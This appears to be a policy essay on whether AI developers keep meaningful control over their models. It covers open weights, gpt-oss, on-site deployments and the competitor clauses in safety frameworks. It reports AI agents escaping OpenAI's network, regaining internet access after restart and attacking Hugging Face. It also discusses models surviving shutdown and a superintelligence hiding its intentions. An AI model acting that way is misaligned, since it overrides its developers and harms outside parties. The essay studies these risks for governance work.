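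Open models brought a more direct benefit in Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents, where an open model helped to end a loss of control that a closed one had caused. According to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, said that Hugging Face had used open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones.

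These benefits have to outweigh the misuse that open models make possible, which could include biological attacks that kill many people. Someone who thinks that an AI takeover is likely, and that companies and governments are handling the threat badly, might accept the risk of misuse for the sake of better safety research, but someone who expects them to handle it well has much less reason to. The benefits would also shrink if closed developers gave outside researchers deeper access to their own models.

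The case for publishing models applies to open models at roughly their present level. Once a model can greatly speed up AI research, or can copy itself to new computers and keep itself running there, publishing it would spread the abilities that make a takeover possible, and the research benefit would probably no longer justify publishing it. Until then, other people's open models and a closed developer's shutdown switch can be useful together, because research on the open models can improve the alarms the switch depends on.

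### When the switch fails altogether

The July agents crashed a server, set off alerts and left tens of thousands of messages, but Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it is ready to act. In that case, *d* would be close to zero, and the developer would have no reason to use its switch until it was too late. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

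A model may also become able to survive a shutdown that its developer does attempt. METR studied this in February and March 2026, using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. According to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR concluded that the agents of the time could not have kept an unauthorised operation going if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. But METR expected such operations to become considerably harder to stop within months unless alignment, security and monitoring improved. The July agents regained internet access within about a day of OpenAI restarting its tests. This gives some support to METR's expectation, though OpenAI was not yet making the kind of determined effort METR had in mind.

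A developer can't shut down a copy of the weights outside its control, whether a thief took it or the model copied itself, because the developer can stop only its own servers. The ability to shut down a model therefore depends partly on keeping its weights secure. During the July response, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies it found elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. It could do this because those copies were on computers it controlled.

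## Whether rivals' open models led OpenAI to release gpt-oss

OpenAI can't cut off access to gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b the way it did with its research model, because it published their weights in August 2025. This was a deliberate choice, made while Chinese companies were publishing strong models of their own. It therefore looks as if OpenAI acted on the sceptic's argument and gave up control because rivals had made it worth little.

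Rivals' open models could have led to the release in two ways. OpenAI could have been losing customers and influence to them and published a model to win some back, or it could have become convinced that keeping weights private no longer protected anyone. A company that is losing customers may publish a model even if it thinks the release makes the world less safe, and one that sees no safety value in control may still keep its weights private because it makes money from them. There is good evidence that competition influenced OpenAI. There is much less evidence that OpenAI came to value control less, and most of it comes from a single study.

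### From DeepSeek's R1 to gpt-oss

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 and said that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source and needed a different strategy. OpenAI had not yet decided to change its strategy, and Altman added that some of his colleagues disagreed with him and that it was not the company's highest priority. His remark was about strategy, so we can't infer from it how much he thought control over a model mattered for safety.

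By 1 April OpenAI had decided to release an open model. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, promising a "very capable open language model" within months, OpenAI's first since GPT-2. In July Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI published both models on 5 August.

Altman told CNBC later that month that without a release like this one, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models", according to NDTV. He said this "loomed large" in the decision but wasn't the only factor. NDTV names DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as influences on OpenAI. Kimi K2 can't have prompted the plan, because Moonshot released it about three months after Lightcap's announcement, but it may have strengthened the case for going ahead.

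Open models close to OpenAI's existed before R1. In July 2024, six months before R1, Meta published Llama 3.1 and described it as competitive with GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not respond with an open model. If a comparable open model had been enough to convince OpenAI that keeping control of its models was pointless, Llama 3.1 could have done so. R1 may have been a closer match for OpenAI's best work, but it was also Chinese, and Altman's comments focused on that.

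### What OpenAI stood to gain

Lightcap gave commercial reasons for the release. Startups and developers had told OpenAI they wanted to retrain models for specialized tasks, adjust how fast the models respond, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. A customer with those needs could not use OpenAI's closed models and might well have chosen a rival's open one.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Semafor at the launch that he expected each customer to pick one provider that could supply everything, and that he thought the open models would be "very good for our existing business". OpenAI said that gpt-oss would feel familiar to people who already used its closed models, so a business could run gpt-oss locally and a closed model in the cloud without dealing with a second company.

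Chinese developers had already found ways to profit from giving models away. Alibaba executives argue that the company's open Qwen models lead businesses to buy its cloud computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). Publishing weights can therefore pay for itself regardless of how the developer views the risks.

OpenAI released gpt-oss even though it could take customers from one of its own products. An Amazon executive told Axios (*OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China*, 2025) that the new models should give customers twice as much performance for the price as OpenAI's comparable o4 models, and five times as much as DeepSeek's. Amazon sells the computing power to run gpt-oss, so its figures are partly a sales pitch. But if they are roughly right, some customers had a good reason to stop paying for a closed OpenAI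 model. Taking that risk makes most sense if OpenAI expected to lose many of those customers to rivals' cheap open models anyway.

At a briefing before the launch, OpenAI presented the models as an effort to give users what they wanted. Fortune (2025) said they were also "clearly a strategic response" to competition from open models. It noted that OpenAI had declined to publish benchmark comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen, which had recently beaten American models on important reasoning tests.

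Competition with China also gave OpenAI a possible safety reason to publish, one that holds even if being able to shut down its model is still worth something. Semafor reports that OpenAI had been promoting "democratic AI", meaning models with guardrails that reflect Western values. If honest users adopted gpt-oss instead of an open model with weaker safeguards, they might have fewer accidents. Attackers would be unaffected, since they can choose whichever open model suits them and remove its refusals.

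### What the worst-case study compared

OpenAI compared the dangers of gpt-oss with those of Chinese open models, though it may not have wanted to compare their usefulness. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study behind the model card's conclusions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but could not build such a model from scratch. They retrained the model as this attacker might, for biology and for hacking, and compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3 and, in biology, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

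| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against rivals' open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: practical know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Biology: errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Biology: long written answers | Worse | Too close to separate from all three |
| Biology: troubleshooting laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |
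| Biology: four outside tests, on average | About level | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1; Kimi and Qwen not tested |
| Hacking | Level or worse | No comparison |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran the outside tests. It did not test Kimi K2 or the Qwen model because they came out after it had finished.

The team judged the absolute level of danger by comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already concluded fell short of "High". In biology, "High" means giving novices real help in creating a known biological threat. A retrained gpt-oss that was no better than o3 should therefore fall short too. The hacking results were lower still. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each task to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking challenges.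 They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

gpt-oss matching o3 in biology offers limited reassurance, because the team compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. That version represented the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it. Most attackers would get less from the real o3, which OpenAI still controls, but they could use the full capabilities of gpt-oss.

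The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to rivals' models. The team did not retrain those models or give them all the same tools, so an attacker could get more out of them than the study shows. But the team may not have found the worst that gpt-oss could do, because it had limited data on some skills, including no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and an attacker with better tools might get more out of the model. Some scores are uncertain by several percentage points, and the tests don't measure other things that matter to an attacker, such as how often a model makes things up.

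### Whether the study treats control as worthless

In biology, OpenAI reasoned much as the sceptic does. Other open models were already nearly as capable as gpt-oss, so withholding its weights would have kept little from attackers. Wallace and colleagues still acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and judged that amount acceptable.

The team also treated the loss of control as a drawback. It said it gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to the harm a model would add beyond what existing technology already allowed, because OpenAI could do so little about an open model after publishing it. The team would have had no reason to make this change if it saw no value in control.

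If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had published nothing, the study's hacking results would have been identical, because the team compared gpt-oss only with o3. In biology, the retrained model would still have fallen short of "High". The release would have added more to what attackers could get from open models, so OpenAI might have hesitated longer. The absolute results would still have given it a case for publishing, but it would have lacked most of the commercial reason to do so.

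The order of events supports the same conclusion. Four months before it published the study, OpenAI announced that it would release an open model. Bad results might have stopped the release, and Wallace and colleagues say the actual results contributed to the decision to go ahead, but the results can't explain why OpenAI wanted to release a model in the first place.

Wallace and colleagues share Bengio and colleagues' concern that small additions build up, and warn that a series of releases could bring open models to "High" or beyond. If each developer in turn publishes a model four points better than the best open one, about the gap between gpt-oss and R1 in SecureBio's tests, the best open model will be 20 points better after five releases, yet every developer can truthfully say that it added only four. gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for whoever publishes next. The same could happen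 with the marginal-risk clauses in safety frameworks if each developer measures itself against the last one to lower its safeguards.

### What OpenAI has kept closed

OpenAI released more open weights after gpt-oss, publishing gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort text according to a written safety policy, in October 2025. But its main products have stayed closed. OpenAI listed five launches between 22 September and 4 November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and an image generator, and presented none of them as open-weight.

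OpenAI has also restricted its most dangerous models more tightly than before. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in hacking, the level above "High". With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

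A sceptic might have made the same decisions, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that OpenAI still values control. The sceptic's argument applies only to a model that has an open equivalent, and Astra did much better than GLM-5.3 in the attack tests described earlier. OpenAI also sells access to its closed models, so it has a commercial reason to keep their weights private whether or not this makes anyone safer.

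That commercial reason is clearer with OpenAI's o4-mini. The Amazon executive who spoke to Axios called gpt-oss "very similar" to it. OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept o4-mini's weights private, although by then attackers could download a model about as good. Withholding the weights could have protected very few people, so OpenAI presumably had other reasons, such as concealing how it builds its models.

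Turning away paying customers is better evidence, because it costs a company sales. OpenAI restricted who could buy GPT-6 Cyber, though it could have earned more by selling it to anyone. This suggests that OpenAI thought control over the model was worth something, although fear of lawsuits, or of an order like the one against Fable 5, could also explain the restriction. On the same day, OpenAI opened an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated only "High", to every customer it had approved for advanced security work. It may have thought that control of an ability mattered less as the ability became common, or it may have been confident in the customers it had approved.

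### Meta's changes of course

Meta, by contrast, became less open. It published the weights of its leading models up to Llama 4 in April 2025, but kept those of Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, private a year later. Chinese open models improved a great deal during that year. If strong open models lead developers to value control less, Meta should have had less reason to keep its best model closed in 2026 than in 2025.

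Meta's own interests probably mattered more. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that Meta could afford to publish its models because, unlike closed developers, it didn't rely on selling access to them for revenue. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. His view of the risks and the company's plans for making money could both have changed its policy, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed.

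Then in August 2026 Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Only the month before, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Meta couldn't have built a competitor from nothing in a few weeks, but it could have decided to publish a nearly finished model. Rivals' open models may therefore have influenced this release, but they can't by themselves explain why Meta closed one model and opened another within about four months.

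### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 also caused a political dispute. Reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models prompted an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose signatories asked the government not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first companies to sign. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not on the initial list. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

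OpenAI signed the letter only days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the dangers of powerful open models. Signing was at least partly consistent with OpenAI's earlier position, because its spokesperson had told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and had asked for a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly. The letter also does not oblige signatories to publish a model, so OpenAI could sign it and keep its best weights private.

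The business reasons for signing are mixed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia gains from every additional model because people need chips to run it, whereas cheap open models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to sell shares to the public. By that logic, OpenAI should have chosen not to sign. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have another motive, which is concern about the government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, while Anthropic's models were off the market. A ban on Chinese models would set another precedent for that kind of intervention.

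In the version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page, the signatories accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them, and modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that the benefits are greater because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and many people can find and repair faults in an open model. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them makes each a single point of failure for society.

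The signatories say that control does some good, but that concentrating it in a handful of companies does more harm. This differs from the sceptic's argument, which depends on attackers having an alternative. Someone could accept the signatories' argument and still want each closed developer to have a working shutdown switch. Nvidia took roughly this position three days later, when it launched an alliance in support of open models and wrote that the world needs both open and closed models.

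The signatories had a recent example in Hugging Face's use of open models against OpenAI's agents. Axios reports that commercial closed models had refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns. The example shows that defenders need a capable model that will do security work, but not that the model has to be open, since a closed developer could offer the same help to companies it has vetted.

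### Why Anthropic did not sign

In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a "public good" and that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. He thought forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people who want to do harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

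But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He also thought open models could be riskier than closed ones because developers can hardly monitor or restrict their use and can't withdraw them.

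Amodei worried most that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that publishing weights has little to do with that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. He therefore wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of someone else's. He also proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to address misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions.

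Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) presents Amodei's post as an answer to accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its business from competing open models. His opposition to a ban counts against the accusation, since a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Mandatory testing could still help Anthropic, and David Sacks and other critics have warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies. Amodei wrote that the tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and that new training methods might make these models safer.

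How much the tests would favour closed developers depends on what they measure. If testers look only at what a model can do with its safeguards removed, equally capable open and closed models would get the same result, and the closed developer would get no credit for being able to withdraw its model. If testers also count monitoring, account suspensions and shutdown, the closed model could pass where the open one fails. Amodei doesn't choose between these approaches in his post, but a government that adopted his proposal would have to, and so would have to decide how much a developer's control is worth.

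## Whether closed developers now sell models they cannot recall

Dario Amodei warned that developers can't withdraw open models. Four months later, on 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could have Claude running on machines in their own buildings. Anthropic had never before let Claude run outside its own and its cloud partners' data centres. Google had been selling Gemini models for use on customers' premises for more than a year, including a version with no connection to the outside world.

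Most of the customers that Amazon named want Claude on site because of rules about where they can keep data. Open models may also have pushed vendors to offer closed models on site. They probably gave some buyers more bargaining power, because a bank that can download a good open model no longer has to accept a closed one on the vendor's terms.

### Gemini without a connection to Google

Google announced in April 2025 that customers would be able to run Gemini on Nvidia systems on their own premises, in installations from a single server to hundreds of racks (Shirodkar, 2025). In the connected version, Google manages the hardware and links it to Google Cloud. The air-gapped version runs entirely inside the customer's perimeter, with no link to Google Cloud or the public internet, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*.

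SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* reported on 27 August 2025 that Gemini was generally available on air-gapped systems, where Google has less control, but only in preview on connected ones. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers. The US government has approved the air-gapped system for Secret and Top Secret projects, according to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*.

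Google can't monitor, throttle or stop an air-gapped copy of Gemini remotely, and someone has to carry any corrected version into the building. Google's staff might be able to switch the model off in person, but only if the customer lets them in.

### Claude and OpenAI's models on AWS hardware

AWS's on-site product, AI Factories, is a set of AI chips, storage and networking equipment that AWS installs and runs in a customer's data centre. The customer supplies the space, electricity and cooling. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026) report that OpenAI's models, as well as Anthropic's, are becoming available on AI Factories. Claude Fable will be available in only a limited number of regions, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises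 environments* (2026).

These installations are not air-gapped. Customers' prompts and Claude's answers stay in the building, but AWS still manages the equipment through one of its ordinary cloud regions, according to Business Quarter. Anthropic's diagram of the system, as described in HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), shows software updates coming through the same region. AWS can therefore probably stop Claude remotely, though a customer that cut the connection might keep it running for a while.

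Anthropic already needed AWS's help to stop Claude on Bedrock, so it gives up less control than one might expect by offering the model on-premises. But the hardware now stands in a building that neither company controls, which may make the weights easier to steal. Automated safety checks run inside the customer's data centre, but Amazon says that model developers have no access to customers' content. If someone finds a new way past the checks, Anthropic may have to wait for the customer to report it.

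| Offer | Who runs the equipment | Link to the outside | Who can stop the model remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected | Google | To Google Cloud | Probably Google |
| Gemini, air-gapped | People inside the customer's perimeter | None | Nobody |
| Claude or OpenAI's models on AI Factories | AWS | To an AWS region | Probably AWS |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines | The customer | The customer decides | Nobody outside the customer |

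Anthropic set security requirements that AWS had to meet. Amazon says Anthropic agreed partly because of Nitro v7, new AWS hardware that isolates each customer's work even from AWS staff, according to UA.News' *AWS cloud service to allow running Claude model in data centers*. The security requirements don't show whether Anthropic was more concerned about safety or about competitors copying its weights, because a developer that considered control worthless for safety might still set them to prevent copying.

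Few of these installations can be running Claude yet. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months once the data centre is ready, so a customer that ordered in December would wait until at least March 2027. Wheatley describes the Turkish bank Akbank as already using Claude on site, but Amazon says only that the bank is looking to do so.

### Why an isolated copy is less dangerous than a published one

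An attacker who loses access to Google's online Gemini can't switch to a copy inside a Singapore government office, unless they steal the weights or are an employee who already has access. An isolated copy therefore adds almost nothing to *s*, the share of misusers who switch, while publishing the same weights could bring *s* close to 1. A government could also use its own isolated copy for something its contract forbids. The vendor would probably never notice, and might find it hard to enforce the contract if it did.

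Time also separates the two cases when a model turns out to be faulty. Suppose 95% of a model's use is on the developer's own service and 5% is at isolated sites, and that harm is proportional to use. The developer stops its service at once, and the isolated customers install a correction after a month. Compared with leaving the fault alone for a year, this prevents 99.6% of the harm. If the 5% were instead people with downloaded copies who never installed the correction, the developer would prevent 95%. (The numbers are made up.)

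A month is far too long if the model is breaking into other systems, but the air gap offers some protection. OpenAI's July agents got out through the company's internal network. A model on a truly isolated system has no such route, although it could still damage whatever the customer has connected to it. The customer would also have to notice the problem and decide to act, and a ministry or bank with less experience of AI could well take longer than the nine days OpenAI needed to identify its own agents.

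### What an open alternative does for the buyer

An open model may give a buyer more say over where a closed model runs, depending on whether the buyer could use the vendor's cloud at all.

Suppose a company is allowed to use the cloud but would rather run a model on site. A closed model is worth 80 to it in the cloud and 100 on site, and the vendor charges 50 either way. If the vendor offers only the cloud version, the company buys it and comes out 30 ahead. If an open model then appears that would leave the company 40 ahead after hardware costs, the company will choose it unless the vendor offers to install the closed model on site, which would leave the company 50 ahead. The open model therefore gives the vendor a reason to give up some control. The vendor could instead keep both the customer and its control by cutting the cloud price to below 40, but it would earn less.

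If a bank's regulator forbids it to use the cloud, however, a vendor can earn money from the bank only by installing the model on site, so the vendor has a reason to do so even if no open model exists. An open model still helps the bank by limiting what the vendor can charge. If the open model would leave the bank 40 ahead, the bank won't pay more than 60 for a closed model worth 100. That makes the on-site sale less profitable, so open models could even discourage vendors from offering it.

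The three organisations Amazon named are mostly like the bank. Akbank's executive vice-president, Gökhan Gökçay, cited Turkish rules on where banks keep their systems and data, according to Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026). Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes legal software, pointed to law firms' duty of confidentiality. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that the state-controlled oil company Petrobras is still weighing the technical and economic case, along with its requirements for digital sovereignty (roughly, not depending on foreigners for its data and systems).

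Other buyers have more choice, and some have rejected closed developers over data privacy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, citing The Information, reports that the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on its own air-gapped servers rather than trust OpenAI or Anthropic with its data. A large American utility cancelled a test of Fable because Anthropic would not commit permanently to retaining none of its data. Anthropic says it keeps the data to check for misuse, so a safety measure that depends on central control drove this customer away. Running Claude on site answers part of the utility's objection, since any data the system keeps stays in the building.

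Several companies and journalists connect on-site sales with open models. Techzine wrote that organisations with strict data rules mainly had to rely on open models before Gemini became available on site. Cirrascale, a cloud company that sells on-site Gemini, said that such customers had to give up control of their data or "settle for less capable models they could control". TechCrunch, according to UA.News's summary, suggested that the AWS deal could get Claude into organisations that increasingly run open models on their own hardware. That is TechCrunch's interpretation. In its announcement, Amazon cited regulation, data sovereignty and the difficulty of building AI infrastructure.

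These statements show that closed developers compete with open models for on-site customers, but not that any customer got a closed model installed by threatening to choose an open one. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate how few choices buyers had. In May 2026, GitLab (2026), which makes software for programmers, offered teams with no outside connection models from Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and the French company Mistral. It called open models "the only viable path" for these teams, although Google had by then been selling air-gapped Gemini for almost nine months.

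Vendors were also under pressure from one another. In *Amazon is building AI "factories" to run Trainium and GPU racks*, O'Donnell recalls that AWS signalled no interest in 2024 in putting its AI systems in customers' data centres, and that by the time it changed its mind, other large cloud and model companies already had on-site products. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* said that Dell, Lenovo and HPE had been working on such systems for two years. TechTarget listed cost as well as data sovereignty among the reasons for buyers' interest. Google Cloud adds network delay and unreliable connections, which matter to a factory or a ship regardless of what open models can do.

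On-site sales have grown at the same time as open models, and some buyers were plainly considering both. But the stated reasons for the sales are almost all about customers' data, and none is the sceptic's argument that keeping control of a model no longer protects anyone.

### Whether the June shutdown raised demand

The withdrawal of Fable 5 gave customers a reason to want a model that nobody else could switch off, and vendors soon pointed this out. On 22 June, ten days after the order, VIDIZMO (2026) cited the withdrawal in a press release for software that runs entirely on the customer's own infrastructure. The press release shows that VIDIZMO thought this would help sell the software, but it doesn't show whether anyone bought it.

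Interest in keeping AI under local control had been growing before the shutdown. IDM's *On-Premise AI Stack Targets Regulated Industries* cites an Info-Tech Research Group survey in which 72% of IT leaders named data sovereignty and regulatory compliance as their main AI challenge, up from 49% a year earlier. Google had announced on-site Gemini 14 months before the Fable order, and AWS had launched AI Factories six months before it. Only the addition of Claude and OpenAI's models came after the order, and it was announced at the conference where AWS unveiled Nitro v7. That launch could explain the timing as well as the order could.

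The customers fit the theory in one respect. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals, and all three organisations that Amazon named are in Turkey or Brazil. But none of the three mentioned the shutdown in their published reasons. Gökçay spoke of building the "sovereign infrastructure" that Akbank needs, but he attributed that need to Turkish law.

AI Factories would also protect customers poorly against another such order. AWS is an American company that runs the equipment and can access it remotely, so the US government could order it to cut off foreign customers' on-site Claude, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Claude on-premises* that customers with Claude in their own data centres still depend on both AWS and Anthropic. An air-gapped Gemini would keep running after such an order, though Google might have to stop supplying updates. Customers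 who mainly fear another shutdown would do better with an air-gapped Gemini or an open model. Any rise in demand caused by the events of June should therefore appear more in private use of open models, which OpenRouter's traffic figures exclude, than in sales of Claude.

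## Whether one developer's lowered safeguards lead others to follow

Selling Claude to a bank to run in its own data centre loosens control over a few copies of one model. Lowering safeguards could have a much wider effect, because several developers have reserved the right to relax theirs if a rival does.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The companies differ a good deal in what they would change after a rival's release and in what they would have to do before making that change.

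### What the clauses allow

| Company and date of text | What a rival's model can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires for the same kind of capability | Confirm the rival's position rigorously; find no meaningful rise in overall risk; tell the public; stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | The safeguards Anthropic requires at a capability threshold | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own; press the US government to regulate |
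| Google, April 2026 | Whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable; how well Google must secure the weights | Weigh the rival's model along with other factors, such as how widely Google will deploy its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as "critical" at all | The catastrophe would happen without this particular model |

OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Its April 2025 framework let it release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The conditions it attached are the strictest in the table. But the last one, that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, requires little if the rival's model is open-weight and users can strip out its refusals, because almost any filter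 on a closed model would meet it.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A year later, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it did not promise to stay safer than that developer.

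Meta's test applies earlier than the others, when the company rates how dangerous a model is. Meta rates a model "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. Once a comparable model exists, a new one could fall short of that rating however dangerous it is, just as neither of Parfit's two shooters was essential to the victim's death. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

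Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider that similar models are already available with few safeguards when it decides whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable. It doesn't list this consideration for models that could speed up AI research or act against their developer's intentions. The distinction makes sense, because the argument from switching applies only to misuse. For securing weights, however, Google allows the comparison for both kinds of risk.

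Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools and specifically mentions open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Those existing tools could include other AI models.

### What replaced Anthropic's clause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements for future models and could lower them if its rivals were laxer. Under the new one, it starts with weaker requirements and adopts stronger ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

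Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards but changed what it plans to do when its models become more dangerous. For example, its old policy would eventually have required security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the weights. Anthropic now recommends that level of security for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help double the rate of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers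 a close race against a careless rival, the situation marginal-risk clauses are written for. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

Anthropic also set rules for using the marginal argument. If it considers the industry's total risk high but goes ahead partly because other developers would pose the risk anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern it, must both approve the risk report. The old clause didn't require this approval, though it applied only when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to.

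OpenAI has changed less. In May 2026, it still called the framework containing its clause "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it may change or remove the clause.

### How one defector could reset the standard

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month. Four of them block 90% of these requests and the fifth blocks only 50%. Together they let 900 through, 500 of them at the fifth developer. The other four now invoke clauses like OpenAI's and cut their filters back until they block 51%, so that each is still slightly more protective than the weakest. The total rises to 2,460. (The numbers are made up.)

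Relaxing the safeguards makes no difference if everyone the careful developers refused would have gone to the weak model and kept trying until it answered, but it nearly triples the number of dangerous answers if none of them would have gone there. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should prevent the second outcome, but only if OpenAI can tell which case applies.

The condition also gets easier to meet as more companies relax their safeguards. The first company to follow the defector lets through an extra 390 requests, which raises the total by 43%. The fourth also adds 390, but this raises the total by only 19% because the total is already much larger. A company that looks only at the percentage it adds to the total can therefore find relaxing its safeguards more acceptable the later it acts.

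Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response to a rival, its promise to stay more protective than that rival would keep them at least slightly stronger than the rival's. A company that had made no such promise could match the rival or go lower, and other developers could then use that company as their benchmark instead.

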